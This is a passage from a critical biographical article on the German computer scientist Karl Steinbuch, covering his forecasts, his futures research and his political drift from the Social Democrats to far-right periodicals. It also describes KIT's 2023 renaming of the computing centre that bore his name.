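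Steinbuch wanted a "cybernetic state" that would organise its functions as rationally as possible but use them only for goals that people had consciously chosen. In *Falsch programmiert* he also called for social control of raw materials, energy sources and the means of communication. He argued that private owners would put their own interests first, and that taxpayers would have to step in after a disaster anyway.

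Choosing the goals is the difficult part. Steinbuch wrote that everyone who suffers from a wrong decision has a right to take part in making it. He also wanted the advice of experienced anthropologists, psychologists and sociologists to count for more than "old parchments" when society settled its values. He did not explain what should happen if the public rejected the experts' advice. Klaus Nippert, the archivist quoted by KIT, says that Steinbuch thought little of participatory structures and understood politics as "central steering", a common view at the time. Seefried suspects that his appeals to participation in 1968 and 1969 were partly an attempt to win over the Social Democrats.

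*Programm 2000* continued Steinbuch's criticism of West German research and education policy. Widrow and colleagues credit this book and *Falsch programmiert* with predicting, thirty years in advance, the structural economic crisis they saw in Germany in 2005. They do not quote the prediction, and a general warning of economic decline would have fitted many other periods.

### Futures research

From 1966 Steinbuch promoted *Zukunftsforschung* (futures research) as a new scientific activity. He limited the term to work that used tested methods, especially mathematics, to reach certain or probable statements about the future, which excluded surveys of what the general public expected. He considered technology the easiest thing to forecast, because innovations take years and a lot of money to develop, so change comes fairly steadily.

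Steinbuch did not follow his own definition strictly. He regarded the computer as the most important tool of futures research, yet Seefried finds that he ran no simulations himself and mostly extended existing trends. He had earlier insisted that the field should observe developments without proposing goals, but in 1968 he began to call for "concrete, criticisable" utopias. This briefly brought him closer to the writer Robert Jungk, who put desirable futures at the centre of his work. In 1969 Steinbuch clashed openly with Jungk and with critical students, and he then withdrew from the futures-research networks. According to KIT, his research group on technical forecasting in Karlsruhe prepared the ground for its present institute for technology assessment.

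### Too much information

Steinbuch later came to see information as a problem. *Maßlos informiert* (Steinbuch), or "Informed Beyond Measure", is subtitled "The Expropriation of Our Thinking". One chapter describes how information "confuses" life in society, with sections on the destruction of experience, communication and the foundations of liberal coexistence. Other chapters deal with "manufactured unreason" in the media and the "informational inadequacy" of human beings, by which he seems to have meant that people cannot absorb everything that reaches them.

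In 1968 Steinbuch had expected computers to spread enlightenment. Now he titled one section "At the limits of the Enlightenment" and another "The limits of computers". The change was not sudden, since the KIT-Archiv lists an October 1971 lecture on whether the media were overtaxing consumers. He had not given up on technology or politics, and he called the last section "Hope for a liberal future".

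### How the forecasts have fared

Admirers tend to restate old forecasts in modern terms, so the date and the original content matter.

| Forecast | Date | Reported by | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning systems will become very important in many fields in the coming decades | 1959 | Aumann | Correct |
| Machines that learn are the way to automate translation and the search for new mathematical laws | 1959 | Aumann | Correct |
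| Automata will develop functions their designers never thought of | 1962 | Aumann | Correct |
| Computers, communications and entertainment electronics will merge | 1966 | Widrow and colleagues | Correct |
| Information banks will replace encyclopedias | From 1966 | Seefried | Largely correct |
| Teaching machines will replace some of the work of elementary-school teachers | 1960s | Seefried | Mostly wrong so far |
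| Large general-purpose computers will solve problems such as X-ray diagnosis | 1971 | Aumann | Largely correct |
| After 2000, people will view films and text messages on portable minicomputers | Not given | KIT | Correct |

The two examples from the 1959 lecture, translation and mathematical proof, have held up best. Early translation programs used dictionaries and rules written by people. The systems of 2026 learn from large amounts of text and translate fluently between many languages. AI systems have also proved theorems that people had failed to prove for decades. Steinbuch was right that learning would succeed where step-by-step programming had stalled. But he gave no date, and neither the learning matrix nor his proposed mutation of programs became the main method. He also sometimes claimed success too early. In 1968 he listed translation among the things computers could already do,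 although the results were still crude.

Steinbuch's record looks good beside some other forecasts of the period. *2000 Revisited* (Dobroć and Rothenhäusler, 2020) describes a West German television film of 1972 about a day in the year 2000. The filmmakers correctly predicted very fast trains but missed home computers, e-mail and mobile phones. Their hero gets his newspaper by fax, and his workplace uses punched cards. The American strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener also did better than the film, predicting pocket-sized communication devices and vastly more powerful computers in 1967. Seefried thinks Steinbuch probably drew on Kahn for some of his forecasts, though Steinbuch's book on information banks had already appeared in 1966.

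Steinbuch's forecasts cannot be given a fair overall score, because KIT and Widrow and colleagues list only his successes, and nobody appears to have counted the failures. Warnings are especially hard to judge because, as Seefried points out in her foreword to *2000 Revisited*, people may act on them and prevent the predicted outcome.

### The information society and Moore's law

KIT claims that Steinbuch developed the concept of the information society and that the term did not exist before him. It offers no evidence, and the title of his 1966 book refers to an "informed" society, which is a slightly different term. The idea was also not his alone. According to Seefried, the American sociologist Daniel Bell had outlined a "post-industrial society" in 1962 and later developed it into a full theory in which services, trained specialists, information technology and theoretical knowledge become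 central. Steinbuch was an early and effective advocate of a similar idea in West Germany, with more emphasis than Bell on technology and less on social structure.

The other claim is that Steinbuch anticipated Moore's law. In 1965 the American engineer Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on an integrated circuit was doubling about every year, and expected this to continue for at least a decade. He later changed the interval to two years. KIT reports that Steinbuch showed, a year before Moore, that the storage capacity of computers had grown exponentially, and that he suspected this growth would continue.

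If the date is right, Steinbuch was perceptive to recognise the exponential growth of computer memory so early, but he did not formulate Moore's law. Moore's law is about how much engineers can fit on a single chip, which is why it became a guide to the falling cost of computing. A computer's storage capacity depends on how many memory units it has as well as on how much each unit holds, so a customer can double it without any technical progress by buying twice as many units.

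## Honours, the move to the far right and the removal of his name

### Honours

By the mid-1960s Steinbuch was known on both sides of the Iron Curtain. According to the KIT-Archiv, he held a visiting professorship in Moscow in 1961, went to Stanford in 1964 and returned to Moscow in 1966. That year he became a member of the Leopoldina, the academy of natural scientists in Halle, East Germany. The date of his membership comes from RelBib's library record, *Steinbuch, Karl 1917-2005*.

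The KIT-Archiv lists six awards but gives no dates for them. Steinbuch won the German non-fiction book prize for *Mensch, Technik, Zukunft* (1971), which shared its title with his television series. He also received the Wilhelm Bölsche medal in gold, probably for his books too, since the medal is named after a popular science writer. Baden-Württemberg, his home state, gave him its medal of merit. His other awards included the Jakob Fugger medal and the gold medal of an international congress on aviation and space medicine.

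The remaining award, the Konrad Adenauer prize for science, may also reflect his politics. It probably came from the Deutschland-Stiftung, a foundation that Maegerle, in *Studienzentrum Weikersheim*, describes as staunchly nationalist.

### From the Social Democrats to the Christian Democrats

In the late 1960s Steinbuch worked with people of very different politics. In December 1967 he joined the first board of the Gesellschaft für Zukunftsfragen, an umbrella association for futures research. According to Seefried, the board also included Werner Holste, an industrial manager; Rüdiger Proske, a Social Democratic television journalist; and Ossip Flechtheim, a political scientist to the left of the Social Democrats. Early in 1968 Steinbuch and Robert Jungk planned a journal called *Zukünfte* ("Futures"), but the publisher withdrew.

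The association had great faith in state planning. It asked the new federal government to fund at least six large institutes for futures research, each with a hundred or more staff and about eight million marks a year. The government did not fund them. By then the association's members were quarrelling with one another.

Steinbuch sympathised with the Social Democratic Party (SPD). Its leader, Willy Brandt, became chancellor in October 1969, and KIT reports that there was talk of Steinbuch as minister for education and science, which it attributes to the broad political appeal of his ideas. Brandt chose another Karlsruhe professor, Hans Leussink, who belonged to no party.

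Steinbuch also wrote two open letters to Brandt, in 1969 and 1972, which many daily newspapers printed. According to the KIT-Archiv, he called on the chancellor to ensure more reason and more respect for the rule of law at the universities, where student protest was then at its height. Many readers wrote in response, and at Karlsruhe the letters led to a dispute about whether professors should be politically active at all.

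The archive's description implies that Steinbuch addressed the first letter to Brandt as chancellor. If so, he wrote it in the last months of 1969, at about the time he was being discussed as a possible minister. The letter was therefore not a break with the SPD, and in 1971 he was still advising a working group on research policy that reported to the party's national executive. He went over to the Christian Democratic Union (CDU), the main conservative party, in 1972.

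The archive contains no explanation for the change. The letters suggest that the universities were a major reason for it, and Steinbuch had already clashed with left-wing students in 1969. His other themes had hardly changed. The KIT-Archiv lists a text of October 1970 on "the technical intelligentsia as a political force" and another from about the same time on using expertise to realise humane intentions, either of which a Social Democrat who believed in planning could have written.

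### "Kurskorrektur" and the campaign against the left

In 1973 Steinbuch published *Kurskorrektur* ("Course Correction"), in which he attacked left-wing views. An audio cassette accompanied the book, and he prepared a talk with the same title for Saarbrücken in February 1974. According to ITIV, his former institute, he took leave that year to concentrate on his writing, and a colleague ran the institute from April to September.

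His manuscripts from 1974, catalogued in the KIT-Archiv's *"Eigenes 9", Teil 1*, show what he was campaigning about:

| Title in English | Occasion | Date in 1974 |
|---|---|---|
| On the intellectual climate in our country | Übersee-Club, Hamburg | 18 February |
| Post-industrial or post-liberal epoch | Not clear | 18 February |
| The unconscious state | ZDF, a national television channel | March |
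| In defence of our liberal constitutional state | Not given | May |
| Media policy is power politics | ZDF | 28 July |

Steinbuch evidently saw himself as defending a liberal order against the left. He was also turning from technology towards the state and the media, although he still gave a talk for the engineering company Bosch on the future of industrial society. The titles cannot show how well he argued, but none of them suggests far-right views. In the mid-1970s many West German conservatives, and some Social Democrats, made similar complaints about the universities and broadcasters.

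He also continued to defend technology. His papers included the printer's copy of *Diese verdammte Technik* ("This Damned Technology", 1980), subtitled "Facts against Demagogues". Its contributors included Theodor Heuss, West Germany's liberal first president, and Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister. Heuss had died in 1963, so the book must have contained at least some older texts.

Steinbuch stopped teaching at the end of the 1979/80 winter semester and retired in 1980. By his own count, 400 graduate engineers, about 80 engineers with doctorates and about 20 professors had come out of his institute.

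In 1982, two years after Steinbuch retired, the government of Baden-Württemberg made him chairman of a research commission. The state's premier, Lothar Späth of the CDU, appointed 28 members from science and business to draw up guidelines for the state's development through technical innovation, research funding and the transfer of technology from universities to companies. This was close to what Steinbuch had demanded in the 1960s. His appointment shows that a mainstream conservative government still valued his advice.

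In 1984 Steinbuch published his best-known polemic, *Unsere manipulierte Demokratie: Müssen wir mit der linken Lüge leben?* ("Our Manipulated Democracy: Must We Live with the Left-Wing Lie?"). The KIT-Archiv calls it a bestseller and describes it as a criticism of the political views of Heinrich Böll, the novelist and Nobel laureate. In 1989 he published *Die desinformierte Gesellschaft* ("The Disinformed Society"), a bitter reversal of the title of his 1966 book.

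### Weikersheim and the periodicals close to the NPD

One section of Steinbuch's political papers is named after the Studienzentrum Weikersheim, a conservative study centre in northern Baden-Württemberg. According to Maegerle, a critic of the centre, Hans Filbinger founded it in September 1979. Filbinger had resigned as state premier the year before, after the public learned of his past as a naval judge under the Nazis. The centre aimed for a "spiritual and moral renewal" in response to the student movement of 1968 and the left-wing social theorists of the Frankfurt School.

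Maegerle shows that the centre brought mainstream politicians together with the far right. Späth sat on its board of trustees, and the former federal president Carl Carstens lent it his prestige. Federal agencies gave almost 400,000 marks towards its events between 1988 and 1993. But its speakers included Alfred Schickel, who disputed the number of Jews murdered by the Nazis. In 1987 Rolf Schlierer, a spokesman for the far-right Republikaner party, joined the board of trustees. The centre expelled him in 1989, after the magazine *Stern* exposed his role and he chose to stay with his party.

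The heading in Steinbuch's papers shows that he had dealings with the centre, but not how close they were or whether he had anything to do with its far-right speakers. Späth was also involved with the centre, so the connection alone does not prove extremism.

KIT stated in 2017 that in old age Steinbuch regularly published articles in periodicals close to the National Democratic Party (NPD), a far-right party founded in 1964. This is stronger evidence of a move to the far right than his link to a study centre with a mixed membership, because writing repeatedly for such periodicals is a deliberate choice. However, KIT does not name the periodicals, date the articles or quote from them, so its statement does not show what he argued in them.

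Steinbuch died at his home in Ettlingen, near Karlsruhe, on 4 June 2005, shortly before his 88th birthday.

### The computing centre named after him

In 2008 the Karlsruhe computing centre became the Steinbuch Centre for Computing. Steinbuch's political path was already known by then. The KIT-Archiv had taken over his papers in July 2005 and catalogued them between December 2006 and October 2007. They included extensive political writings and correspondence, as well as the Weikersheim files. The choice of name may have rested on his scientific reputation alone, but KIT has not explained in its later statements how far anyone considered his politics at the time.

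For Steinbuch's centenary in 2017, KIT's president, Holger Hanselka, said that the university did not share the political views Steinbuch had held in old age, but that this did not diminish its recognition of his life's work. KIT went ahead with a celebration on 13 October. According to KIT's *Celebration of the 100th birthday of Karl Steinbuch*, Hasso Plattner gave a lecture that led from the learning matrix to deep learning, the method behind most present-day AI. Hanselka then handed Plattner the diploma thesis that Plattner had written under Steinbuch in 1968.

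The university changed its position six years later. On 10 November 2023 KIT (2023) announced that it was distancing itself from Steinbuch and would rename the centre the Scientific Computing Center from 1 January 2024, keeping the abbreviation SCC. KIT cited new findings that Steinbuch, as a young man in the Nazi era, had "identified with unacceptable acts of war".

### What Guhl found

For these findings, KIT cites a 2020 article by the historian Anton F. Guhl in the journal *Technikgeschichte*. Its title, which translates as "Course Corrections of a Technocrat", plays on the title of Steinbuch's 1973 book, and its subtitle describes the article as a study of his political turn to the right after 1970.

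KIT's release does not specify the acts of war or how Steinbuch expressed his support, whether in a letter, a diary or a publication. A notice on his former institute's website states more strongly that he "advocated" such acts. Advocating an act means arguing for it, while identifying with it can mean approving of it afterwards. Neither text states that he committed the acts himself. The known facts of his war service are not enough to work out what KIT meant.

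Biographical reference works also cite Guhl's article for the statement that Steinbuch joined the Nazi Party and the National Socialist German Students' League. KIT mentions neither membership in its announcement, and the KIT-Archiv's biographical sketch omits both from its list of his organisations. Membership alone would not show how convinced he was, since people joined for their careers as well as from belief. Support for particular acts of war would be stronger evidence of conviction, so the missing details are important.

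Guhl has since worked on the Nazi history of KIT's predecessor institutions. He lectured on it in Karlsruhe in June 2025, according to idw's *Wissenschaft und Nationalsozialismus*, and a presentation of his research project on the Technische Hochschule in that period was scheduled for January 2026. Steinbuch did not come to Karlsruhe until 1958, so he is at most a small part of that history.

### When the turn began

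KIT and Guhl appear to disagree about when Steinbuch moved to the right. In its 2023 release, KIT describes his views as moderate during his "scientifically creative phase" and dates his far-right positions to the years after his retirement. Guhl's subtitle puts the turn to the right after 1970.

The two dates are compatible if they refer to different steps. Steinbuch had joined the conservative camp by 1972 and was campaigning against the left by 1974, long before he retired. That made him an opponent of the SPD but not an extremist. The known evidence that he moved to the far right comes later, above all from articles he wrote in old age. KIT's account is misleading only if it implies that he was politically inactive or neutral until 1980. The KIT-Archiv notes that his political work grew steadily from the late 1960s and eventually outweighed his role as an expert on data processing.

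### A technocrat throughout?

It is harder to decide whether Steinbuch changed his mind or followed his earlier ideas to the right. His views showed a good deal of continuity, as he always trusted experts and industry more than popular movements. Nippert says that Steinbuch thought little of the reform programmes of the 1960s and, like many people then, saw nature conservation as a brake on economic growth. So he was likely to find the CDU more congenial when students demanded a say in running universities and environmentalists began to question growth.

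His way of explaining social problems did not change much either. In *Falsch programmiert* he had blamed the *Hinterwelt*, the German intellectual tradition he opposed. In the 1970s and 1980s he blamed the left, and again accused his opponents of manipulating what people thought.

On other points he reversed himself. In 1968 he had wanted social control of raw materials and energy, and had partly blamed the *Hinterwelt* for Nazism. The Weikersheim centre wanted to restore historical continuity and the influence of Christianity, aims much closer to the thinking he had attacked in 1968. He moved further right when he published in periodicals close to the NPD. His belief in technocracy can help explain his impatience with the left, but not that move, since many other believers in planning stayed with the Social Democrats.

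Guhl's findings also raise the possibility that Steinbuch returned in old age to attitudes he had held in his youth. Proving this would take evidence that he kept those attitudes through the 1950s and 1960s, but what he published in 1968 suggests that he did not.

### Scientific merit and the name

The main argument for keeping the name, made in Hanselka's 2017 statement, is that a university can honour Steinbuch's technical work while rejecting his far-right articles. He did that work, including the learning matrix, before he wrote the articles, and it does not depend on his political beliefs.

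Naming a building or an institution after someone records an achievement, but it also holds the person up as an example, including to staff and students whom the far right would like to exclude. A university can withdraw that honour and still teach the work, cite it and give its author credit. KIT did roughly this in 2023, when it continued to describe Steinbuch as one of the founders of computer science.

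KIT's reasoning is less convincing than its decision. In 2017 it knew about the articles and kept the name, although Steinbuch had written them as a mature and famous man. In 2023 it dropped the name because of views he had held in his twenties, under a dictatorship. KIT could have argued that the findings about his twenties ruled out the comfortable explanation that his extremism was merely an aberration of old age, but it did not. It also called the findings new, although Guhl's article had appeared three years earlier, and did not explain the delay.

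*Preventing Extremism* (2024), KIT's announcement of a conference on 17 July, uses Steinbuch's turn to right-wing extremism as an example of how extremism can arise in universities. The university's archive organised the conference, which dealt with extremism in present-day Germany, how individuals become radicalised and what institutions can do to prevent it. Nippert, who had helped to catalogue Steinbuch's papers, said KIT wanted to show that it "takes a critical look at extremism and rejects it".
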